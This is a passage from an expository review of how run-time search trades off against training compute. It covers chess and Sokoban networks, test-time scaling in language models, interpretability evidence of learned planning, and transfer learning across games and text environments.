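The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost games while programs play on, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. A forum post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned the claim of grandmaster-level play, but its author later accepted that unpublished results from the researchers supported the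 claim.

The network still had weaknesses that a little lookahead would fix. It takes only the current position as input, so it can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers added a check for this, but the program still can't plan to avoid being forced into a repetition. It also has trouble finishing games it is winning. Checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five both have a predicted winning chance of about 100%, so the program may switch between the two plans and complete neither. It sometimes drew or even lost from winning positions.

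To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish agreed. So the program that played on Lichess had some help from search, but only in positions it was already winning easily.

In a tournament between programs, the transformer scored 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data scored 2711. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close this gap. The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela, with and without search:

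| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Without search, the value networks evaluate the position after each legal move, which is about 30 positions. A search with 400 simulations therefore needs roughly 13 times as much computation, and it added 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. Making the transformer 30 times larger, from 9 million to 270 million parameters, added only 274 points. By these figures, search added more strength per extra operation during play than enlarging the network did. The comparison is rough because the programs had different networks and training methods.

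The labels also took a lot of compute to produce. Stockfish spent as much time on them as it would need to choose about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each. Even if training and running the network took no compute, it would have to choose that many moves before it saved any engine time, and it would still play worse than Stockfish. The network's developers call it impractically slow for computer tournaments. They were testing how much of a search algorithm a network can absorb, and the network would make little sense as a way of saving compute.

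### Smaller language models that think for longer

A language model can use extra run-time compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning, revising its answer, or producing many answers and selecting one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison between these methods and putting the compute into a larger model. It tested a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on high-school competition mathematics. The model either revised its answers repeatedly or searched for a solution with the help of a verifier, a second network that scored each step.

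Revising an answer helped most with easy questions, where the first attempt was usually close, while harder questions also needed some fresh attempts. By choosing the mix of revisions and fresh attempts for each level of difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched the results of 256 independent answers with as few as 64.

They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered only once. For a model with N parameters, training takes about 6·N operations per token and running it takes about 2·N. If a model is M times larger, both costs are M times higher. A developer who spends the same total on the small model can instead multiply its run-time compute by

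M + 3·(M − 1)·(training tokens / run-time tokens).

With M set to 14, the three workloads in the experiment give very different allowances:

| Run-time tokens per training token | Extra run-time compute for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

If people will use the model relatively little, the compute saved by training a smaller model allows much more run-time compute per question. The small model then generally did better on easy and medium questions. The larger model was usually better on hard questions or under heavy use. Extra run-time compute barely helped on the hardest questions, because the small model rarely produced anything close to a right answer for the verifier to pick.

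The comparison favours the small model in some ways. The larger model got no extra run-time compute, and the compute estimates leave out the 2,048 answers per question that Snell and colleagues used to measure difficulty. They acknowledge the second problem, and a practical system would need to identify hard questions with less compute.

Later results made the case for small models look stronger, at least in mathematics. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 competition problems. The best method again depended on the problem's difficulty, and also on the reward model that scored the steps. The reward model has to be stored and run too, so the whole system needs more memory and compute than the small model's size suggests.

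MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that, on three science and mathematics benchmarks, a model without reasoning would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. But developers also train reasoning models to reason well, so this gain doesn't come entirely from longer answers.

### Training a model that will answer many times

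Developers can plan training and run-time compute together, because a developer who expects a model to make many attempts can train it differently. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fix one budget for training and another for running the model, then look for the best combination of model size, amount of training data and number of attempts.

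A smaller model gets more attempts for the same money. Their main example allows 140 billion operations for each token served, which pays for one pass through a model with 70 billion parameters or 100 passes through one with 700 million. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 5%, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of solving a question. But questions differ in difficulty, so 5% may only be an average. If the model has a 10% chance on half the questions and no chance on the others, 20 attempts at each will solve only 44% of all the questions. Roberts and colleagues therefore estimate how p varies between questions, instead of applying the formula to the average.

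Researchers fitted a model to 106 networks with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They found that, for eight fairly simple tasks, developers should train much smaller networks on much more data than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. They then trained some of these smaller networks, which did better than networks trained by the usual rule with the same run-time budget. The advantage remained after further training on examples of good answers.

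This result depends on being able to recognise a correct answer. Roberts and colleagues count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which makes sense when a program can test each attempt, as with computer code or formal proofs. Without a reliable way to tell good answers from bad, 100 attempts may be no more useful than one. The experiments also used no network above a billion parameters, so applying the result to current leading models requires a large extrapolation.

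Small models can also lose some of their price advantage by writing more. *When2Think* (2026) finds that reasoning models with 7 billion parameters tend to use more tokens than models with 32 billion, but give fewer correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model needs less than a quarter as much computation per token, so it is still cheaper per answer unless it writes more than 4.6 times as many tokens. But if a user has to ask again after a wrong answer, the larger model may well be cheaper. More thinking can also lower the total cost, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

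### Where the gains level off

Reports on reasoning models often plot accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis is a tenfold increase in compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread these charts. Suppose accuracy is 50% with 1,000 tokens, 60% with 10,000 and 70% with 100,000. These points form a straight line on the chart, which looks like steady progress even though the second 10-point gain took ten times as many extra tokens as the first.

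Many measurements show even less progress. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, separates the effect of turning reasoning on from the effect of raising the limit on how long a model may reason. Turning reasoning on could help a lot, though the gain was six times as large for one model as for another. Raising the limit then did almost nothing, mostly because the models weren't using all the tokens they already had. That kind of plateau is weak evidence of what would happen if the models did reason for longer.

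Run-time compute has a clearer limit on questions that depend on knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its higher settings with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 improved by 3–5% on one benchmark when its effort went from low to medium, but gained nothing more at high effort, although its reasoning more than doubled in length. Some models, including GPT-5 mini, made up more facts when they reasoned for longer. A model that never learned somebody's date of birth can't work it out by reasoning, although it may end up guessing. Snell and colleagues had chosen mathematics for their experiments because they expected extra reasoning to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs.

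Agents that act over many steps have a different problem, because more run-time compute can make them less accurate. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on four kinds of task, letting them interact for longer and longer. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell, at a point that depended on the model and the task. The agents failed some tasks they had solved with a smaller budget, because the growing record of earlier steps interfered with their reasoning. Better memory might raise this limit considerably, as it did for models learning unfamiliar games.

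Looped networks also reach a ceiling. *Parcae* (2026) describes language models that trained with an average of between 2 and 12 loops and then ran with up to 24. Their prediction error after T loops follows the curve

L(T) = L_∞ + Z·e^(−z·T),

where L_∞ is the error that remains however many loops the model runs, Z sets how much error looping can remove, and z sets how quickly it does so. If z is 0.5, for example, four loops remove 86% of that error and eight loops remove 98%. In practice, the gains stopped at around the number of loops used in training. A developer who wants a looped model to benefit from more thinking therefore has to pay for more loops during training as well.

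These results don't show that run-time compute has a single general limit. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. No method was always best, but for a given type of model, the best result from any method kept rising with the compute budget. So when one method levels off, another may still make good use of extra compute. All these measurements on language models may quickly go out of date, especially those from 2025.

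The accuracy figures also leave out the compute that run-time search uses when a problem recurs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that extra thinking normally improves only the current answer, so an agent that meets the same problem later has to repeat the search. It can avoid this by saving the result in its memory or training on it, which is called amortisation. Saving a result is worthwhile only if the agent will need it often enough, and the break-even formula applies here too.

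### Exchange rates on familiar tasks

Nearly all these experiments tested systems on the kind of task they had trained for. Jones's agents played Hex on the board size they had practised on, and AlphaGo Zero played only Go. Ruoss and colleagues took their ordinary test positions from Lichess chess games played a month after the training games. Of those positions, 14.7% were also in the training set, and the rest were new positions in the same game. Snell and colleagues adapted their model to mathematics problems from the same collection as the test problems. It's harder to tell which tasks are familiar to a large commercial language model, because its developers rarely disclose the training data.

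The exchange rates therefore apply to improving performance on familiar tasks, and don't measure how much compute it takes to generalise. On an unfamiliar task, the network guiding the search may be much less reliable. In the planning experiments described earlier, search sometimes made up for a weak heuristic on new problems and sometimes wasted its whole budget following one. The fifteen-for-ten rate could greatly overstate or understate the value of search in such cases.

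Changing the task also restarts the count of queries needed to make up for the training compute. In the Hex example, the agent must play 640 million moves before the extra training saves as much compute as it used. If the rules changed after every million moves, the agent would never reach that point under one set of rules, and the extra training would be worthwhile only if most of its benefit carried over to the next set.

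## What trained networks compute: search or heuristics

Training may produce a search algorithm inside a neural network, even when the program picks each move with one pass through the network and nobody wrote any search code. The chess transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues, for example, could be calculating a few moves ahead in its layers or combining thousands of rules of thumb about good positions, and its moves alone don't show which. The difference matters for generalisation because a learned search procedure could find answers that no stored rule covers.

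Researchers have found plans inside networks that play Sokoban or chess, and collections of heuristics inside networks that do arithmetic or play Othello. None of these studies has found a single search procedure that a network uses for many unrelated tasks.

### Probes and interventions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some fact about the task from these numbers. Most probes are linear. For each possible answer k, the probe multiplies the activations g by a list of weights w_k and adds up the results:

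s_k = w_k · g.

The probe then predicts the answer with the highest score. A large probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes small. They also train comparison probes on the raw input or on a network with random weights, and these probes should do much worse.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A chess network's activations might reveal how many pieces stand on light squares even if that number never affected a move. Researchers therefore also use interventions, in which they change the activations and test whether the behaviour changes as expected. One method adds w_k to g, so that the network represents answer k more strongly. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a slightly different input, and ablation sets some activations to zero. Any large change can disrupt a network, so these experiments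 need a comparison, such as a random change of the same size.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from rewards alone. The networks had no search algorithm or model of the game. The best-known version runs three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It solved 99% of the easiest test levels, compared with 84% for a network with built-in simulated look-ahead.

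The network also behaved as if it planned. When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. This suggests planning, but heuristics might also need several passes to carry information across the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of this type. They used a probe to predict, from the 32 numbers each layer has for a square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), the probe needed only 160 weights. It did far better than a similar probe on the raw board, and its predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When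 the agent had to wait before moving, the predictions became more accurate with each pass.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Changing the last layer in this way made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of attempts and push the box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%.

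Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Using it to change the network's activations could usually redirect a box, unless the new direction led to an obvious dead end. A probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but using it in the same way redirected the agent only 7% of the time. The network seems to use the information read by this second probe mainly when the agent isn't pushing a box, which would explain why Bush and colleagues had more success redirecting the agent on levels with a long walk.

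The network also learned to delay. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles. Its plans also improved faster while it circled than at other times, so the extra steps seem to give it useful time to compute.

### The algorithm the Sokoban network runs

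An agent could use heuristics to produce a single sequence of future moves and then follow it, so having a plan doesn't prove that it searched. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network assigned values to competing plans and chose the best. They found none and concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search in this way.

A more detailed study the following year makes the network look more like a searcher. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process to individual weights. It works roughly as follows:

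1. The network marks possible first steps next to the boxes and possible last steps next to the targets.
2. It extends these routes a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue straight on, and turns mainly when something is in the way.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can take its place.
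4. If two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

This is search in a modest sense, since the network generates alternatives and selects one. Its evaluation is crude, because it doesn't appear to compare route lengths. It usually selects a shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019.

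The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, but its procedure can work on larger ones because it applies the same small rules at every square. It solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made the weights that extend routes 40% stronger. However, the rules describe how boxes move in Sokoban. If the agent could also pull boxes, the network would have no rule for extending a route that used a pull.

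Learned planning was also faster than conventional search but solved fewer levels. One of Guez and colleagues' larger networks solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours.

The Sokoban results count against the view that ordinary training can't produce search. They count less against Vendrov's position. Vendrov doubted that training favours inner search but made an exception for randomised mazes, and Sokoban levels are also randomised.

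### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its usual tree search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were more likely to require looking ahead.

The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether it used information about future moves. They focused on the third half-move, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the resulting activations into the original run one square at a time. In one layer, copying the activations for the square where the piece would land on the third half-move reduced the log-odds of the correct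 first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares with no obvious role averaged 0.55.

A probe also identified that landing square with 92% accuracy, versus 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Part of the network carries information from this square back to the landing square of the first move. In over 10% of the puzzles, removing that single connection reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5.

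This is strong evidence that the network uses information about at least one future move, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network rated two first moves almost equally. Disrupting information about a later move in one line often made the network favour the other line. This suggests that the network's choice depends on the consequences of both moves.

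Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. Some connections operate at several distances, so the network seems to reuse parts of its method within chess. Other connections matter mainly when a checkmate is near, and the method varies with the pattern of squares involved. Cruz acknowledges that these tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

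Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban network that look-ahead can emerge when training involves no search. Its network, like AlphaZero's, learned to predict the choices of a Monte Carlo tree search, and some internal look-ahead is a good way to do that.

### When heuristics override the look-ahead

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles that the same chess network gets wrong. It uses the logit lens, a method that shows which move the network would choose if processing stopped after a given layer. In many of the puzzles, which the paper calls forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the network's final choice was wrong.

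The look-ahead was still working in these positions. A probe could identify the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while the solutions often involved giving up a piece. In 68.3% of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

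To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Sacrifices are unusually common in chess puzzles, so these gains don't mean that the altered network would play better in ordinary games.

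In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have preferred the correct one. Leela's full engine, which searches, also solves forgotten puzzles if it has enough time. In these puzzles, run-time search corrects a stored heuristic that works well in most positions but fails in unusual ones.

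### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models produce text one token at a time, but they can prepare for words that come later. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku selected possible rhymes before it began the second line of a couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the next word, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

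The intervention shows that the choice of rhyme influenced the words leading up to it. But the model may not have searched for the rhyme. A stored association could supply words that rhyme with "grab it", and another heuristic could steer the sentence towards one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts the researchers examined, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

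*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links such hidden planning to model size, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses simple interventions to look for where it happens in a language model.

### Correct answers without a general rule

Addition has a short, exact algorithm, so it is a good test of whether training finds compact procedures. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models instead do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. To add 47 and 36, for example, one neuron might raise the probability of answers from 80 to 89, and another might raise the probability of answers ending in 3. Together they make 83 the most likely answer, although neither adds the numbers.

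This suggests that training does not reliably find the shortest program for a task. A collection of such rules can be very accurate on common problems, but it may fail on numbers outside the ranges its neurons cover.

A network trained on the board game Othello shows that a world model can also consist of heuristics. The network received only lists of moves, but probes and interventions showed that it tracked the state of the board. A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, argued that it did this with many separate rules for particular patterns of squares rather than one general rule for turning over discs.

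A model can also predict events well while being wrong about what causes them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and a network that had learned this theory should have picked up the new task easily. But when the researchers looked for a formula that fitted the transformer's force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

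This matters for planning because search needs a model that is accurate for actions the agent hasn't tried. A network that has learned only the shapes of orbits can continue a planet's path, but it can't predict what will happen if a second star passes close by. But the test checked for only one theory, so the network may have learned some other useful description of the orbits.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, compares the network's success to Kepler's, who described the shapes of orbits before Newton explained them. It notes that the failure persisted with up to 20 billion tokens of training data, and links what a transformer learns to its inductive biases, the kinds of solution its design favours. More data of the same kind may therefore not be enough.

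### How both sets of findings can be right

A network can build search out of heuristics. The Sokoban network's planning algorithm applies a simple rule, "continue straight unless something is in the way", from both ends of a route and prunes the failures. In Leela's chess network, some parts follow the ways particular pieces move, and others pass the results back to the move under consideration.

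The look-ahead can also be quite limited. The chess experiments show that the network considers a later move in one or two promising lines, but not that it examines nearly all the possible lines. It probably chooses those lines mainly by heuristics. This is close to the kind of search that Vendrov accepted as possible but would not call very search-like.

Different methods also suit different tasks. A language model sees many similar sums, so rules for common patterns can reduce its errors quickly. Sokoban levels rarely repeat, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead can help more. Heuristics found in an arithmetic network are therefore weak evidence about whether a Sokoban network plans, and vice versa.

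### What would show general-purpose search

The strongest evidence of general-purpose search would be a single mechanism that a network reuses across unrelated tasks. Suppose a network learns Sokoban, chess and delivery scheduling. Researchers could find the parts that extend and compare plans in Sokoban, then disable them. If the network also got much worse at chess and scheduling, but could still do tasks that need no look-ahead, those parts would probably be used for planning in all three. The tasks without look-ahead are an important control, because disabling something more basic, such as the ability to read the input, would hurt performance on every task.

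A harder test would change the rules without changing the weights. The researchers could give the network a new rule that lets the Sokoban agent pull boxes, then check whether the same parts of the network produce plans that use pulls. A network with a separate planner for each familiar game would probably fail, while one with a general search procedure should succeed if it can represent the new rules accurately.

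The experiments fall well short of this. Cruz found reuse at different distances within one game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they trained a separate agent for it. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Language models are better candidates because one set of weights handles many unrelated tasks, but their size makes it much harder to trace a complete algorithm in them.

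## Whether training on some tasks helps on others

Researchers can test whether a network has learned reusable skills, without looking inside it, by training it on some tasks and measuring how it does on others. They call the effect transfer, which is positive if scores on the other tasks improve and negative if they fall. People who expect stored heuristics to generalise are right only if transfer is common and large, while supporters of specialised agents expect to retrain for each task. In most experiments, training on one task helps on others, but usually much less than it helps on the task itself.

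### How to measure transfer

Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone's 2009 survey, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, lists several ways to compare an agent that has practised on other tasks with one that starts from scratch. The initial advantage is the difference in score before either agent practises the new task. Final performance is the score each agent eventually reaches. Total reward is the sum of an agent's scores over training, and time to threshold is how long an agent takes to reach a chosen score.

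Training on other tasks can improve some of these measures and worsen others. Suppose an untrained agent starts at 0 points in a new game, improves by 2 points per hour and levels off at 90. An agent with practice in other games starts at 30, but improves by only 1 point per hour and levels off at 70.

| Measure | Beginner | Experienced agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial score | 0 | 30 |
| Final score | 90 | 70 |
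| Total over 40 hours | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Total over 100 hours | 6,975 | 6,200 |
| Hours to reach 50 points | 25 | 20 |
| Hours to reach 80 points | 40 | never |

A researcher would report positive transfer after 20 hours but negative transfer from the final scores. The earlier practice also takes time. If it took 60 hours, the experienced agent needed 80 hours in all to reach 50 points. That extra time matters less if many later tasks benefit from the same practice.

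Many recent studies of language models measure only the initial advantage, so they can miss a benefit that appears after further training. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes world models that learned to predict the next picture in between 2 and 20 games and were then tested on five new ones. Before training on the new games, no model predicted more than 3% of the pictures exactly. After training on 1,000 recorded moves of human play from those games, the model that had seen 2 games predicted 26.8% exactly and the model that had seen 20 predicted 35.3%. Experience of more games helped the models learn the new ones, although it gave almost no benefit at the start. The experiment used one training run per model, and the researchers developed the practice method while looking at the same five games.

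### Early results on Atari

Actor-Mimic, a method that Emilio Parisotto, Jimmy Ba and Ruslan Salakhutdinov introduced in 2015, trained one network to imitate separate expert networks for several Atari games. The researchers then used its weights as the starting point for new games. The pretrained network learned Breakout and Video Pinball faster than a network that started with random weights, perhaps because it had already learned to keep a ball in play with a paddle in Pong. In some other games the earlier training helped little or even hindered learning.

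A year later, DeepMind's Progressive Networks prevented forgetting by freezing the existing network and adding a new one for each game, so the system grew with every game. The new network could use the features the old one computed but couldn't change them. Reusing old features helped on most of the new games in the Atari tests but slowed learning on a few, presumably because a new network can come to rely on old features that don't suit the game.

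Pretraining on other tasks helped DeepMind's 2022 model Gato, which uses one set of weights for many tasks, learn some held-out tasks. On the Atari game Boxing, however, a network with random initial weights did better than any of the pretrained ones. Gato's developers suspected this was because the game's images were too unlike the pretraining data.

Two other projects from that year had more success on Atari. Multi-Game Decision Transformers trained a network on recordings of 41 games, then fine-tuned it on five held-out games, as Luo and colleagues describe. The pretrained network did better than one trained from scratch on the same small amount of data from the new games. Aviral Kumar and colleagues trained a network on 40 games using offline Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from recorded play, and it also adapted quickly to new games. These results don't contradict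 Gato's failure, because that concerned a single game and both of these networks had seen only Atari, where games share a screen format and controls.

### Why transfer can be negative

When a network trains on several tasks at once, their gradients may conflict. A task's gradient g gives the rate at which its error rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small distance η in the opposite direction. A step that reduces the error on task A changes the error on task B by about

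−η · (g_A · g_B).

Suppose the network has only two weights, with g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−2, 1) and η = 0.01. A step for task A reduces A's error by 0.10 but increases B's by 0.05, because the dot product g_A · g_B is −5. If the network trains on both tasks together, it follows the sum of the gradients, (1, 2). A's error then falls by only 0.05 and B's doesn't change.

Differences in reward scale can make this worse. In the basic form of policy-gradient training, the reward multiplies the gradient, so a success worth 500 points produces an update 500 times as large as a success worth one point. Early Atari researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This makes the games more comparable, but the agent then gets the same reward for hitting a 10-point target as for a 1,000-point one. GRPO, a common training method for language models, instead compares the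 rewards from several attempts at the same task and divides the differences by the spread of those rewards, which cancels the scale.

An agent can also learn a habit that suits one game and fails in another. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) reports on seven policies, one for each combination of combat, obstacle-course and dodging games in training. Adding obstacle courses made the policies worse at a survival game called Last Stand, because they kept moving forward and fell sooner. Less practice at dodging doesn't explain the drop, because adding combat games also halved the share of dodging data but did not cause the same drop.

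### Picture puzzles and small games

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between categories of visual puzzle. They trained a model on one category at a time, then tested it on two held-out environments from each of six categories. The algorithmic tasks involve following a procedure on a grid, the cognition tasks include rotating objects and completing patterns, and the graph tasks include finding shortest paths. The table gives the change from the model's score before training, with scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

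| Training category | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
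| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Training on one category improved the score on another in 25 of 30 cases. The average change was 3.8 points, compared with 6.7 for new environments in the same category. Training on geometry had the worst effect on other categories. Meng and colleagues suggest that many geometry tasks require only a single quantity, such as an area, so the model learns to read the answer off the picture instead of working through the steps. They didn't test this explanation.

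They also argue that training on varied categories transfers best, because training on cognition produced the largest total gain. But that total includes the gain on cognition itself. Without it, cognition ranks fifth out of six. If you also leave out the cognition and logic columns, which improved whatever the model trained on, cognition ranks first again on average. Geometry, in last place, is the only category whose rank is the same on all three measures.

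Those two columns account for over three-quarters of the net gain between categories. A benefit that comes from any training at all may be shallow, such as learning to answer in the required format.

In another experiment, the model trained on a single game and played all four:

| Training game | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
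| FrozenLake | +97.4 | −2.7 | +6.5 | +8.6 |
| 2048 | +25.7 | +6.0 | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| Minesweeper | +45.0 | +1.0 | +41.3 | +9.6 |
| Sokoban | +35.4 | +0.9 | +5.1 | +26.3 |

Meng and colleagues describe transfer between these games as sparse and fragile, although 11 of the 12 scores on other games improved. The gains average 12.2 points, compared with 42.8 on the game used for training. They are also uneven, and without FrozenLake, a simple navigation game, the average falls to 4.4.

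The one negative result was in 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones. The model had trained only on FrozenLake, which rewards cautious local moves, and Meng and colleagues think this habit conflicts with the need to reorganise the whole board in 2048. Training included no second game that could have produced conflicting gradients or a different scale of reward.

### Text environments

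Transfer was even weaker in a study of language models acting in text environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time. The environments were WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a grid world).

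Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training. In the other four, they rose by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one, but the changes varied widely. Of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen environment, scores rose in 28 and fell in 12.

Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained model searched for the key details and found the right product. This is a fairly clear case of a useful method carrying over, which was easier because both environments depend on search.

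Training on BabyAI reduced the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 but raised the smaller model's from 15.3 to 28.4. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the larger model came to depend on that list. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same training affected the two models differently.

Differences between interfaces can also hide transfer. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent that knows what to do but phrases it wrongly gets no hint how to fix it. Xi and colleagues found that models trained in other environments had particular trouble with ALFWorld and SearchQA, which is also strict about actions and gives little feedback.

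Training in a second environment did little damage to existing skills. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the larger model scored 86.3 on WebShop, down from 86.5. It scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly higher than the 80.9 it reached with TextCraft training alone. But the order of training had a large effect on performance in unseen environments. A model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order, possibly because BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it easier to start with.

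### Dialogue games and one-way transfer

Training on one game may improve play in another without the reverse being true. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, fine-tuned copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 15 roles from nine games. Each copy learned from 585 transcripts, then played all 15 roles. The games included Taboo, where one player gives clues to a forbidden word, and games where players describe grids or explore rooms.

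Training on spatial games generally helped most on other games, including purely verbal ones, and some roles improved more from training on another game than from training on their own. In one game, a player instructs a partner to reproduce a grid. Training on this instructing role raised the score for describing a grid in a second game by 20 points, but training on the describing role lowered the instructing score by 12.9 points. In Taboo, training on either giving clues or guessing lowered the score on the other by about 13 points.

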